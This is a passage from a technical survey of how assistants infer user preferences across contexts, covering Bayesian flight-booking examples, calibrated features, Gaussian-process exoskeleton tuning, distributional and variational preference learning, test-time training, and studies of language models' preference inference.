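All three assistants would book Flight 2 for the first private trip if they asked nothing. The partly sharing assistant expects to gain 0.06 from query one, because there is a 29% chance that the traveller picks the cheaper flight, which would lead it to book Flight 1 instead. If the traveller's effort in answering counts as a loss of 0.02, this assistant should ask, whereas the assistant with one model would not.

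If the partly sharing assistant books Flight 2 without asking, the traveller can still switch to another flight. A price-minded traveller picks Flight 1 from the three with probability 0.72, a balanced one with probability 0.31 and a time-minded one with probability 0.05. A switch to Flight 1 therefore raises the probability that the traveller is price-minded from 17% to 55%, and the assistant books Flight 1 next time. The assistant also learns from the traveller's choice how much to share between business and holiday trips. The probability that preferences are the same on both starts at 50%. It falls to 17% if the traveller switches to Flight 1 and to 43% if they switch to Flight 3, and rises to 65% if they keep Flight 2.

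Separate models look as good as partial sharing in this example because the traveller's preferences changed. Suppose instead that the traveller still puts time first on holiday and is choosing between two flights. One scores 0.8 for cheapness and 0.4 for shortness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.7. An assistant with separate models calculates an expected reward of 0.60 for the cheaper flight and 0.55 for the faster one, so it books the cheaper one. With partial sharing, the expected rewards are 0.51 and 0.62, so the assistant books the faster flight, which gives the traveller 0.3 more reward than the cheaper one would.

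The even odds were a guess. An assistant that started with a 90% probability that the preferences were the same would need two corrections instead of one. If the assistant has records of how often other travellers' holiday preferences match their business ones, it could use them to set a better starting value.

Treating two contexts as either identical or unrelated is also crude. When the employer stops paying, the traveller starts to care about the fare but presumably dislikes a night at the airport as much as before.

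### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues turned their distinction between stable preferences and changing saliency into a learning method. In the simplest version, the reward for a state *s* is

$$R(s) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \phi'_i(\phi_i(s), s)$$

Here φ_i is an ordinary feature between 0 and 1, such as the robot's distance from the stove. The *calibrated feature* φ′_i adjusts this value using the rest of the state, including how hot the stove is. The weights θ_i don't depend on the context. When the stove is off, the calibrated feature should have the same value at every distance, so distance doesn't affect the reward. The designer doesn't have to specify which parts of the state count as context, because a small neural network learns this for each feature.

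The agent trains these networks by asking *contextual feature queries*, in which it shows the user two states and asks which one better respects a single named feature. The flight-booking assistant could ask which booking better protects the traveller's savings, a €320 fare that the employer pays or a €200 fare that the traveller pays. The traveller would pick the first. If they then rate employer-paid fares of €200 and €320 as equivalent, the assistant learns that the fare doesn't affect their savings when the employer pays.

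The agent fits each calibrated feature to these answers with the exponential choice model, using feature values in place of rewards. It then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons. Because a contextual feature query is about one feature, the answer doesn't depend on how the user trades that feature off against others. The agent can therefore keep what it learned about stoves when it moves to a task where the user cares more about speed.

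Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil across a table. Each task had three features, such as the angle of the cup or its distance from a laptop, and two circumstances that could vary, such as the heat of the stove and how full the cup was. The main baseline, a multi-task method, learned a shared representation from 10, 25 or 50 different training preferences and then adapted it to a new one. A simpler baseline was trained on only one preference.

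When context affected only one feature, each method received 100 training queries and then learned ten new reward functions from ordinary comparisons. Calibrated features predicted the simulated users' choices better than the baselines in every task, by up to 15% when there were only 5 to 10 of these comparisons. They reached the same accuracy as the baselines with about a tenth as many comparisons. The advantage was smaller when context affected all three features and each method had 300 training queries.

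Some of the new method's advantage comes from the experiment's design. When only one feature was affected, the experiment assumed the user knew which one it was, so the method could use all 100 queries on it. The simulated users' rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, as the method assumes. The baselines had to learn that structure, though they could use more flexible reward models.

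Twelve people then taught the system how their preferences about a utensil-carrying robot depended on context by answering 100 queries about its distance from a person and 100 about its distance from the stove. They rated calibrated features trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers significantly above the uncalibrated ones. Ratings improved from 25 to 50 answers and then levelled off. The study shows that people can answer these queries, but it did not compare the method with the multi-task baseline, so it does not show that the queries are the most efficient way to learn people's preferences.

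Participants also differed in how context affected their preferences. For the distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same pattern, while the other six described five variations on it. For the stove, seven shared a pattern and five had their own variants. An agent could start from the common pattern, but it would still have to ask each user about their preferences.

The method needs features that a person can understand and judge one at a time. In the simulations, where circumstances varied continuously, it sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant because the randomly chosen queries had not covered the relevant situations well enough. For example, it could fail to learn that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off.

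### Contexts that vary smoothly

Some contexts, such as walking speeds, have a natural distance between them. A speed of 1.00 metres per second is closer to 1.25 than to 1.50, so a person's preferences at 1.00 may also be more like their preferences at 1.25. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, used this to adjust exoskeletons, motorised devices that a person wears to support a joint. Feedback on exoskeletons is hard to collect because the user has to physically try every setting.

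Their method, CCPL, models the user's preferences with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. An input consists of a device setting *x* and a context *c*. Before seeing any feedback, the model assumes that the correlation between the utilities of two inputs is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell_x^2}\right) \exp\left(-\frac{(c-c')^2}{2\ell_c^2}\right)$$

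The length scale ℓ_c controls how much information is shared between contexts. With a very small ℓ_c, each context is learned separately, as with independent models, and with a very large one, context makes no difference, as with a single pooled model. In the simulations, each context variable took five equally spaced values from 0 to 1 and ℓ_c was 0.5, so the utilities of the same setting had a correlation of 0.88 in neighbouring contexts and 0.14 at opposite ends of the range.

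Nine healthy adults provided the human data. Six of them tried 101 ankle settings at each of three walking speeds. Six, including three of the same people, tried 26 elbow settings in each of five conditions that combined different loads with different amounts of prior exercise. After each setting, they rated it as acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous, then compared it with the previous one. Baek and colleagues estimated reference preferences for each person and condition from all of this feedback. They then checked how closely each model could match the reference using only five settings per condition:

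| Correlation with reference | Independent models | Pooled model | CCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.720 |
| Elbow | 0.476 | 0.392 | 0.526 |

For the elbow, pooling was worse than not sharing, and partial sharing was better than either. Independent models would have needed about eight settings per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match CCPL's result with five.

The advantage shrank with more feedback, and for the elbow it reversed at 16 settings per condition. The reference may partly explain this, because Baek and colleagues fitted it separately for each condition, so an independent model fitted to 20 of the 26 elbow settings is bound to resemble it. On held-out answers, CCPL still predicted better than independent models at every amount of feedback. But with only five settings per condition, the pooled model predicted the elbow answers better than CCPL,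 which weakens the case for tracking context there.

Baek and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption in simulations by mixing a preference pattern that changed gradually between contexts with one that was unrelated from context to context. Compared with independent models, sharing raised the average correlation with the true preferences by 0.122 when preferences were fully smooth and lowered it by 0.123 when they were unrelated. In an even mixture, sharing made no difference to the correlation but still led to slightly better recommended settings, since finding a good setting doesn't require knowing the whole pattern.

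The human data appear smooth, in that preferences tended to be more alike in nearby conditions for all 12 combinations of person and study, though the trend was almost flat for one person. But the group was small, and Baek and colleagues analysed feedback they had already collected rather than letting CCPL choose settings for anyone.

This would be harder to apply to flights, because there is no obvious distance between a business trip and a holiday. The assistant could count the circumstances that differ between two trips, but who pays probably matters more than which day the traveller leaves. It would therefore need a separate length scale for each circumstance, and enough trips to estimate them all.

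### When the context is missing from the data

Both methods fail if the data omit the circumstance that matters. The same problem arises when an agent learns from many users without recording who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference learning does with such data.

An ordinary reward model gives each option a single score and fits the scores to all the comparisons with the exponential choice model. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against each of the other options. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, in which every pair appears equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. The reason is that the best-fitting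 scores *u* satisfy, for every option *a*,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + \exp(u(b) - u(a))} = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

If *a* meets every other option once, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is the number *a* actually gets. An option has a higher predicted total than another only if it has a higher score, so the two rankings must agree.

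An option can win most comparisons and still be worse on average. Suppose an assistant learns from the choices of many travellers, none of whom make mistakes. An hour is worth €35 to 60% of them and €10 to the rest. The first group prefers flight B to flight A by €20, and the second prefers A to B by €80. A is better by €20 on average, but B wins 60% of the comparisons, so the assistant gives B the higher score.

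Suppose the list also includes flight E, which takes nine hours like A but costs €210 instead of €200. Every traveller prefers A to E. Those who value an hour at €35 prefer B to E, while those who value it at €10 prefer E to B. Flight A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with E, for an average of 70%. Flight B wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average is 60%. The assistant therefore ranks A first, even though no traveller's preferences have changed and nobody would book E.

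This resembles the attraction effect, except that the travellers are consistent and the reversal comes entirely from how the assistant combines their answers. Varying the decoy or asking more people would not reveal that the assistant had mixed two groups.

Mistakes can help, because how consistently travellers choose again reflects how strong their preferences are. If travellers choose according to the exponential model with β = 0.05 per euro, those who prefer B by only €20 often pick A by mistake, while those who prefer A by €80 rarely pick B. Travellers then choose B in only 45% of its comparisons with A, and the assistant ranks A first even without flight E.

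Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. The model can output a mean and a variance, or a probability for each of several score levels. The designer can take a wide range as a sign that something missing from the data affects people's answers.

They applied it to chatbot training data in which some people had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A response that explains how to do something dangerous might look good to the first group and bad to the second. An ordinary reward model merges these judgements into one score, whereas the distributional model can represent them as a range of scores, so a cautious agent can judge each response by the low end of its range. This made the chatbot's reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed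 to get harmful answers from a model that should refuse.

Caution is useful in a chatbot that shouldn't help with weapons, but less useful in an assistant booking a flight for one traveller. The assistant can learn from the distribution that travellers disagree about flight B, but not which group this traveller belongs to.

### Starting from other users' choices

If the data record who gave each answer, the agent can treat each user as another context and share information between users. The CAPE method, for example, used other people's complete profiles to choose questions for a new user. But many datasets contain only a few comparisons from each person and no profiles.

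*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early approach to this problem. *Variational preference learning*, or VPL, trains two networks together. An encoder turns a user's past comparisons into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, *z*, that describes the user. A decoder then uses *z* to score each response. For a new traveller, a few bookings would be enough to estimate *z*, and the decoder would predict the traveller's other preferences from what similar travellers had chosen. The designer doesn't need to define types such as "price-minded" in advance.

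Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{choices} \mid z)\right] - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \text{choices}) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second penalises the encoder for moving its distribution *q* away from a standard bell curve *p* shared by all users. This penalty stops the encoder from overfitting to a few answers, and λ controls its strength.

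The same penalty can make the method fail. If the decoder can predict most choices from the response text alone, the encoder can avoid the whole penalty by giving every user the same *z*, which leaves the model with a single reward function for everyone again. This failure is called *posterior collapse* and is a known problem with this kind of network. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL suffers from it.

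They compared simple and complex data. In the simple set, two types of user rated descriptions of pets and disagreed only about cats and dogs. The complex sets contained varied prompts and responses, and each simulated user judged responses by one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. GPT-4 had scored the responses on each quality. On the set with four types of user, VPL collapsed with both language models and at every penalty strength they tested.

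Their repair, swap-guided learning, starts by reversing every answer in a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gave the imaginary user an average *z* that was roughly the negative of the original user's, with the same spread, while a collapsed encoder gave both users the same *z*. Kim and Kim therefore added a training penalty that pushes the encoder toward opposite averages and equal spreads. They also made the distribution of *z* more flexible and let the decoder rely more on *z* when it was informative.

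These are the percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly with the larger model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

| Method | Pets | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 60.7 | 62.6 | 57.4 |
| Distributional preference learning | 61.0 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
| VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |
| Swap-guided learning | 100.0 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Distributional preference learning did no better than a single model on the complex sets, as expected, since it doesn't distinguish between users. Swap-guided learning prevented the collapse in every setting, but the gain was about five percentage points with four types of user and one point with two. A *z* that clearly separates the types is evidently not enough to predict most individual choices. The test also used artificial users who each cared about exactly one quality and never changed, so it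 doesn't show how well the methods work for people whose priorities differ between contexts.

#### Putting the user's choices in the prompt

A simpler method uses a language model. The designer puts the user's past comparisons in the prompt, with the options labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and the model predicts the user's next choice. This is *in-context learning*, because the model adapts to the examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

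In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models trained this way use the labels in a user's history. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" and left the text alone. Only 14% of correct predictions changed, even though the history now described someone with the opposite tastes. The models did use the history in some way, since adding it raised accuracy on one dataset's training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned shortcuts that don't help with new choices, such as recognising users by the questions they had asked.

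Their alternative, P-TTT, writes the comparisons into the model's weights. This is a form of *test-time training*, in which a model changes some of its own weights while it is in use. For each comparison, the method takes the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates a weight matrix *W* in selected layers:

$$W_{\text{user}} = W_0 + \eta \sum_i v \, (k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top$$

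*v* is a direction associated with higher reward, and η sets the size of the change. A new response now scores higher if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of responses the user rejected. Reversing every label changes the sign of the sum, which exactly reverses the effect of the user's history. Wang and colleagues prove this for a network with a single adapted layer. In practice, reversing the labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions.

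They compared the methods on two small language models and three sets of simulated users. Two sets again gave each user one quality to care about, and the third, PersonalLLM, gave each user a different mixture of existing reward models. These are the accuracies with the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters:

| Method | Two types of user | Four types of user | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
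| One reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Swap-guided learning | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
| Choices in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuning for each user (MRM) | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

Guessing would score 50%. VPL and swap-guided learning barely beat a model without personalisation, so the repair that worked for Kim and Kim did not carry over to these smaller models. The two papers must have set up their tests differently, because a single reward model scored 63% on two types of user in one paper and 50% in the other. P-TTT's advantage depends on updating the weights in the direction of the user's preferences. When Wang and colleagues replaced that update with one designed for predicting the next word, accuracy on the two-type set fell to 50%. P-TTT ran 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than putting the choices in the prompt, because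 it didn't have to process the history again for every prediction.

In-context learning may still work with better training. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to read up to 16 labelled comparisons and output a predicted preference and a confidence. A penalty keeps the model from becoming certain on little evidence. With the penalty at full strength, the ideal prediction gives the preferred response a probability of 67% after one example and 94% after 16. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as more examples were added to the prompt.

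They also reversed a varying share of the examples and checked whether the predictions shifted in proportion. On pairs of answers to moral dilemmas, their model tracked the mixture more accurately than a language model acting as a judge. This suggests that the weakness Wang and colleagues found comes from how such models are usually trained, not from a limit on in-context learning. But RM-Bench measures whether a model can learn a standard for good responses from examples, which is easier than learning one person's tastes from a few choices.

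### What response times add

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make the stronger claim that a model that sees only which option people chose cannot adapt in context to every new user, even with unlimited examples. Their proof is for a simplified network with a single layer of linear attention. It assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, and that the user chooses according to the exponential model.

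To estimate θ, this network can only average the feature differences between the options in the examples, counting each as positive or negative depending on which option the user chose, and multiply that average by a fixed matrix learned from earlier users. But the average doesn't grow in proportion to the user's weights, because once a user picks the better option nearly every time, caring even more about the difference hardly changes their choices.

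Suppose the options always differ in one feature, by one unit. For a feature with weight θ, the average choice is tanh(θ/2), which runs from 0 for a user who doesn't care to 1 for a user who always picks the higher value. It is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4, so no single multiplier recovers both weights from the average choice. A network that has learned to multiply by 2.16, which is right for a weight of 1, estimates a weight of 4 as 2.1. A traveller who cares four times as much about time as about price then looks like one who cares about twice as much.

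The proof shows only that a particular kind of network cannot make full use of binary choices. Sun and colleagues describe this as a limit on binary choices themselves, even for more expressive networks, but the proof doesn't support that. In the example, 0.46 and 0.96 differ, so a network that could apply a curve instead of a fixed multiplier would recover both weights. The same is true with many features, provided the options differ in enough ways and the user's answers follow the exponential model. Bayes' rule also recovers the weights from enough choices.

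Their solution is to record how long each answer takes. People usually decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, a pattern that psychologists explain with the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, *d*, with random noise on top, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold in either direction. With the thresholds that Sun and colleagues use, the average choice and the average response time are

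$$\mathbb{E}[\text{choice}] = \tanh(d/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{time}] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. Dividing the first by the second gives 2*d*, which is proportional to the difference in reward. For a difference of 1, the average time is 0.23 units, and for a difference of 4 it is 0.12. The quicker answers supply the information about strength that the fixed multiplier loses, and the simple network can then estimate the weights of any new user correctly as the data grow.

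In simulations, Sun and colleagues trained the simplified network and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on one population and tested both models on users from a different population. Without response times, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 92.5% on familiar types of user to 69.4% on unfamiliar ones. With response times, its accuracy was 90.5% on familiar types and 87.5% on unfamiliar ones. Adding response times raised the simplified network's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% on unfamiliar users but lowered it from 93.6% to 87.8% on familiar ones. The simulated users followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so these results show the best case.

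They also used records of 42 people choosing between two options, each of which gave an equal chance of either of two snacks. They set a few participants aside as a new type of user. With 16 example choices, using response times raised accuracy on the new users from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four examples, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

The theory requires more data than a personal assistant will have. To get reliable averages, it assumes that many people with identical preferences answer each question, but the assistant has only one traveller, who answers once. Response times also depend on things other than preference. A traveller might take a long time to choose between two flights because they are close to indifferent, but they might also be reading the baggage rules or answering the phone.

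## Building preference inference into language-model assistants

A flight-booking assistant built today would probably be a language model. Its designer could give it the traveller's past bookings and ask for a recommendation, without writing down a reward function or calculating a posterior. This works only if the model revises its idea of what the traveller prefers as it sees more bookings. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this, and then trained some to do it better.

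### The flight task

The researchers adapted a task that Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022. In each of five rounds, a simulated user considers three flights, each with a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. The assistant recommends one, and the user then reveals which one they wanted. Each user gives every feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 625 possible combinations of weights, and excluding the one where every weight is zero leaves 624 users. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

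With so few possible users, a simple program can calculate the posterior exactly. It starts with all 624 equally likely and, after each pick, rules out those who would have picked a different flight. This is the choice model with infinite β, which is correct here because the simulated users never make mistakes. The program then recommends the flight that scores best on the average of the remaining weights. These are the percentages of correct recommendations, where guessing would give 33%:

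| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma trained on right answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma trained on the program's guesses | 57 | 76 |

Even the exact program makes mistakes, because choosing one of three flights five times has only 243 possible outcomes, too few to tell 624 users apart. The 720 people who played the assistant did much worse than the program and tended to rely on simple rules, such as always guessing that the user wanted the cheapest flight.

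Gemma learned nothing from the picks, even over 30 rounds or when asked to reason step by step. It had trouble applying the weights as well as inferring them. When Qiu and colleagues told it what the Bayesian program had concluded about the user, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Accuracy was higher, at 48%, when they asked Gemma to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5 and left the choice of flight to a separate calculation. This supports the division of labour that Handa and colleagues used for asking questions.

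### Why guesses taught more than right answers

The researchers trained Gemma on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight the Bayesian program would have chosen, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Gemma scored 76% after training on the Bayesian program's recommendations and 61% after training on the always-correct ones. Training on the program's recommendations also worked better for two other small models, with scores of 75% against 62% for Llama 3 8B and 68% against 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

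The three types of traveller suggest why. Suppose the assistant has to recommend one of Flights 1, 2 and 3 before it has seen any picks. In examples with right answers, it recommends Flight 1 to the price-minded traveller and Flight 2 to the other two. The conversations are identical up to that point, so the model is trained on different answers to the same text and cannot learn which is right. The Bayesian program always recommends Flight 2 at this point, because that flight has the highest average reward. In later rounds, its recommendation changes only when the picks justify it, so each example shows the model how to get from the picks to a recommendation.

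In principle, a model can learn the same thing from right answers. If two thirds of the examples continue with Flight 2, the model should learn to favour Flight 2 once it has seen enough of them to average out a lot of noise. But more data may not be an easy way to overcome that noise, because training on more than 6,240 examples brought no significant improvement.

Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that any wrong answers would help, by stopping the model from memorising the examples. But when they replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy. The second was that the program had an unfair advantage because it started by treating all users as equally likely, which was true of the test. When they repeated the training, accuracy fell to 71% with a program that started from Gemma's own assumptions about users and to 66%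 with one that started from the opposite assumptions. Both were still above the 61% from training on right answers. They tentatively conclude that the program's guesses help because they reflect the right amount of uncertainty.

#### Hotels and shopping

The trained models also did better on tasks they had never seen. On hotel recommendations, which have the same structure as the flight task, Gemma's accuracy after five rounds was 37% without training, 53% after training on right answers about flights and 66% after training on guesses about flights. Shopping for real products was the harder test. One simulated user might want a machine-washable shirt and another a size XL, and nobody can list every possible preference in advance, so there is no exact posterior to copy. The corresponding accuracies were 54%, 61% and 73%, compared with 84% for a Gemma model trained directly on shopping conversations.

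Some of this improvement may come from practice with the conversation format, since training on right answers also helped. The gap in scores between the two kinds of training better measures what the guesses added. That gap was 13 points on hotels and 12 on shopping for Gemma, and 11 points on hotels but only three on shopping for Qwen.

Much stronger models have replaced Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024, so the 37% can't be used to predict how a current assistant would do. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason at length before answering, would gain as much from training on the guesses. The comparison between the two kinds of training should apply to newer models better than the scores do, because the problem with training on right answers lies in the examples rather than in any particular model.

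### What the model believes and what it uses

A designer can inspect an explicit posterior directly, but asking a language model for the user's preferences doesn't always reveal what its recommendations are based on. Asking works fairly well for Gemma after training on guesses. Recommendations calculated from its stated ratings are right 72% of the time, close to the 76% for its direct recommendations. But Qwen's stated ratings don't match whatever it uses to choose flights. Recommendations calculated from them are right only 36% of the time, barely better than chance, while its direct recommendations are right 68% of the time.

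Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked inside the two trained Gemma models instead. They first measured how often each model made the same recommendation as the Bayesian program, which was 84% of the time for the model trained on guesses and 69% for the model trained on right answers. When the first model disagreed, it usually leaned toward the program's second choice, which suggests that it used the same method with a slightly inaccurate estimate.

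They then trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. In both models, probes on the middle layers recovered an estimate of the user's preferences, and this estimate was closer to the Bayesian posterior in the model trained on guesses. The probes show that the information is present, but the model might not use it to make its recommendation.

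Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the models use their estimates of a user's preferences by editing the models' activations. They averaged the activations from conversations in which the user clearly had a certain preference, such as for low prices, and blended this average into the activations of a new conversation. If a model uses its estimate, its recommendation should change when the added preference calls for a different flight and stay the same otherwise. This happened 77% of the time for the model trained on guesses, averaged equally over the two cases, and 52% of the time, close to chance, for the model trained on right answers.

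The researchers swapped the two models' estimates to help distinguish how good each model's estimates were from how well it used them. The model trained on right answers rose from 52% to 61% when it was given the other model's estimates. The better model fell from 77% to 61% when it was given the weaker estimates. Better estimates therefore help, but the model trained on right answers still scores lower than the other model when both have them.

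The last comparison used each model's decoded estimates in the program's own calculation. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the program only slightly, from 84% to 86%. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so this model had learned more about users than its recommendations showed.

The edits had to cover eight layers and 33 positions in the text, because changing one layer at one position had no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still detect the estimate, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation. A designer who finds a user's preferences in a model's activations should therefore not assume that the model uses them.

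### Evidence from ordinary use

Real users usually make incomplete requests rather than choosing from three clearly described options. For example, a user might say "Book a flight for my trip" without specifying the cabin class. An assistant that books through software tools then has to ask for the class or infer it from what the user has done before.

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, built a test of preference inference from 459 conversation histories. Suppose a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car. If they now ask for a flight, the assistant should infer economy class, even though no earlier conversation mentioned flights. In the easiest cases, the missing detail appears several times in the history, so the assistant can copy it. In harder cases it appears once, and in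 the hardest it never appears.

They also proposed a method called PREFINE. After each conversation, a language model writes a short description of what the user seems to prefer. A verifier, also a language model, checks the description against everything the user has done so far and sends it back for revision if the evidence doesn't support it. These are GPT-5's scores when the request itself gave no clues. They combine how many of the missing details the model filled in with how often it was right, on a scale from 0 to 100:

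| What GPT-5 received | Detail appears often | Appears once | Never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 52.7 | 48.1 | 21.2 |
| Notes from A-MEM, a memory system | 61.4 | 58.5 | 19.6 |
| PREFINE's description | 82.3 | 76.2 | 39.9 |

GPT-5 is much newer than Gemma 2 but still made poor use of the history it was given. The notes helped when the model could look something up, but not when it had to generalise. PREFINE nearly doubled the score in the hardest cases, though the score was still low.

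Checking the description of a user's preferences mattered more than writing it. In tests with three smaller models, PREFINE scored 57.9 on requests without clues. Without the verifier it scored 13.4, worse than the 29.7 from giving the models the full history. An unchecked description seems to do the same harm as a confident posterior based on bad evidence.

The test makes inferring preferences easier than it would be with real users. Yoon and colleagues created many of their users by combining conversations from a public collection that doesn't record who was speaking. They chose conversations that expressed the same preference and made sure that supporting evidence always outnumbered conflicting evidence. Nineteen people confirmed that choosing a cheap restaurant and choosing an economy ticket both express a wish to save money, but nobody checked whether people who book the first also book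 the second. A traveller might well eat cheaply on their own money and fly business class on their employer's, and PREFINE would then need a description that includes this distinction.

#### Edits and passing remarks

An assistant can also learn preferences from the edits users make to its drafts, as in PRELUDE, a framework Ge Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Their method used a language model to describe in words the preference that would explain the edits. For a new draft, it looked up the descriptions from similar earlier situations. They tested it on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user.

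A user who edits a draft chooses the edited text over the draft and over other edits they could have made, so an edit is much like the push on a robot arm in Jeon and colleagues' account. An edit is more specific than a rejection because it shows what was wrong. But editing takes effort, so the user may have left a sentence alone because they liked it or because they couldn't be bothered to fix it.

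An assistant can also learn from users' offhand reactions. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) converts the user's next message into a reward between −1 and 1 by looking for words such as "redo" and "thanks". The assistant keeps notes that pair a condition with a preference, such as adding type hints when writing code, and uses the rewards to learn which notes to retrieve for each user. It stores what it learns in two sets of numbers. One carries over between sessions, while the other starts from zero each session and fades, so a temporary mood needn't be treated as a permanent preference.

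With simulated users on mathematics and programming tasks, this approach completed as many tasks as a strong alternative and reduced user effort. Reducing effort is a sensible aim, since an assistant that knows someone's preferences mostly saves them from repeating themselves. However, the evidence is very noisy. The small model that writes the notes found 97.5% of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7% of the preferences it recorded were actually present, so the later steps have to filter out most of the notes. The system would also probably count a traveller who writes "thanks, I'll book it myself" as satisfied, though they may have given up on the assistant.

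### Past selections and self-descriptions

All of these studies relied on simulated or assembled users. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 19 computer science researchers who spent about 450 hours over five weeks using a system that writes reports on scientific literature. For each question, the system proposed up to eight actions, such as "Add a section on datasets", and the researchers ticked the ones they wanted. They made 8,103 such decisions and gave reasons for them.

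In a follow-up, 18 of them wrote ten new questions each. GPT-4.1 proposed four actions from each of four starting points: the question alone, research papers the user had picked out, five rules the user had written about their ideal system, and the user's past selections. These are the shares that users selected:

| GPT-4.1 based its proposals on | Share selected | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| The user's past selections | 0.857 | ±0.027 |
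| The question alone | 0.817 | ±0.030 |
| The user's own rules | 0.741 | ±0.034 |
| Research papers | 0.682 | ±0.036 |

Proposals based on users' past selections were clearly better than those based on the users' own descriptions, but only four percentage points better than those based on the question alone. Adding users' papers or rules made the proposals worse than using just the question. Users complained that some proposals brought in their research where it wasn't relevant.

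The margins of error are also probably too narrow. They are about what 640 independent decisions would give, but these decisions came from 18 people, and one person's decisions tend to be similar. The users also gave up nothing by ticking an action on the checklist, since they could have every action they liked, whereas the traveller who picks flight B gives up €120. And the users chose before any report existed.

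The past selections gave GPT-4.1 hundreds of worked examples in exactly the right format, while the descriptions were five short rules, so this comparison doesn't show that people's choices reveal more than their words. Balepur and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which GPT-5 had to predict which actions each user would select. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0.50, GPT-5 scored 0.60 with the user's five rules, 0.63 with five rules it had inferred from the user's past selections, and 0.68 with the selections themselves. The difference between the two sets of rules was within the likely error. Most of the advantage of past selections therefore seems to come from having many concrete examples, and a user who wrote down as many examples might do nearly as well.

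Five newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted only modestly better than chance when they had no history for the particular user, even with 1,000 examples drawn from all the users.

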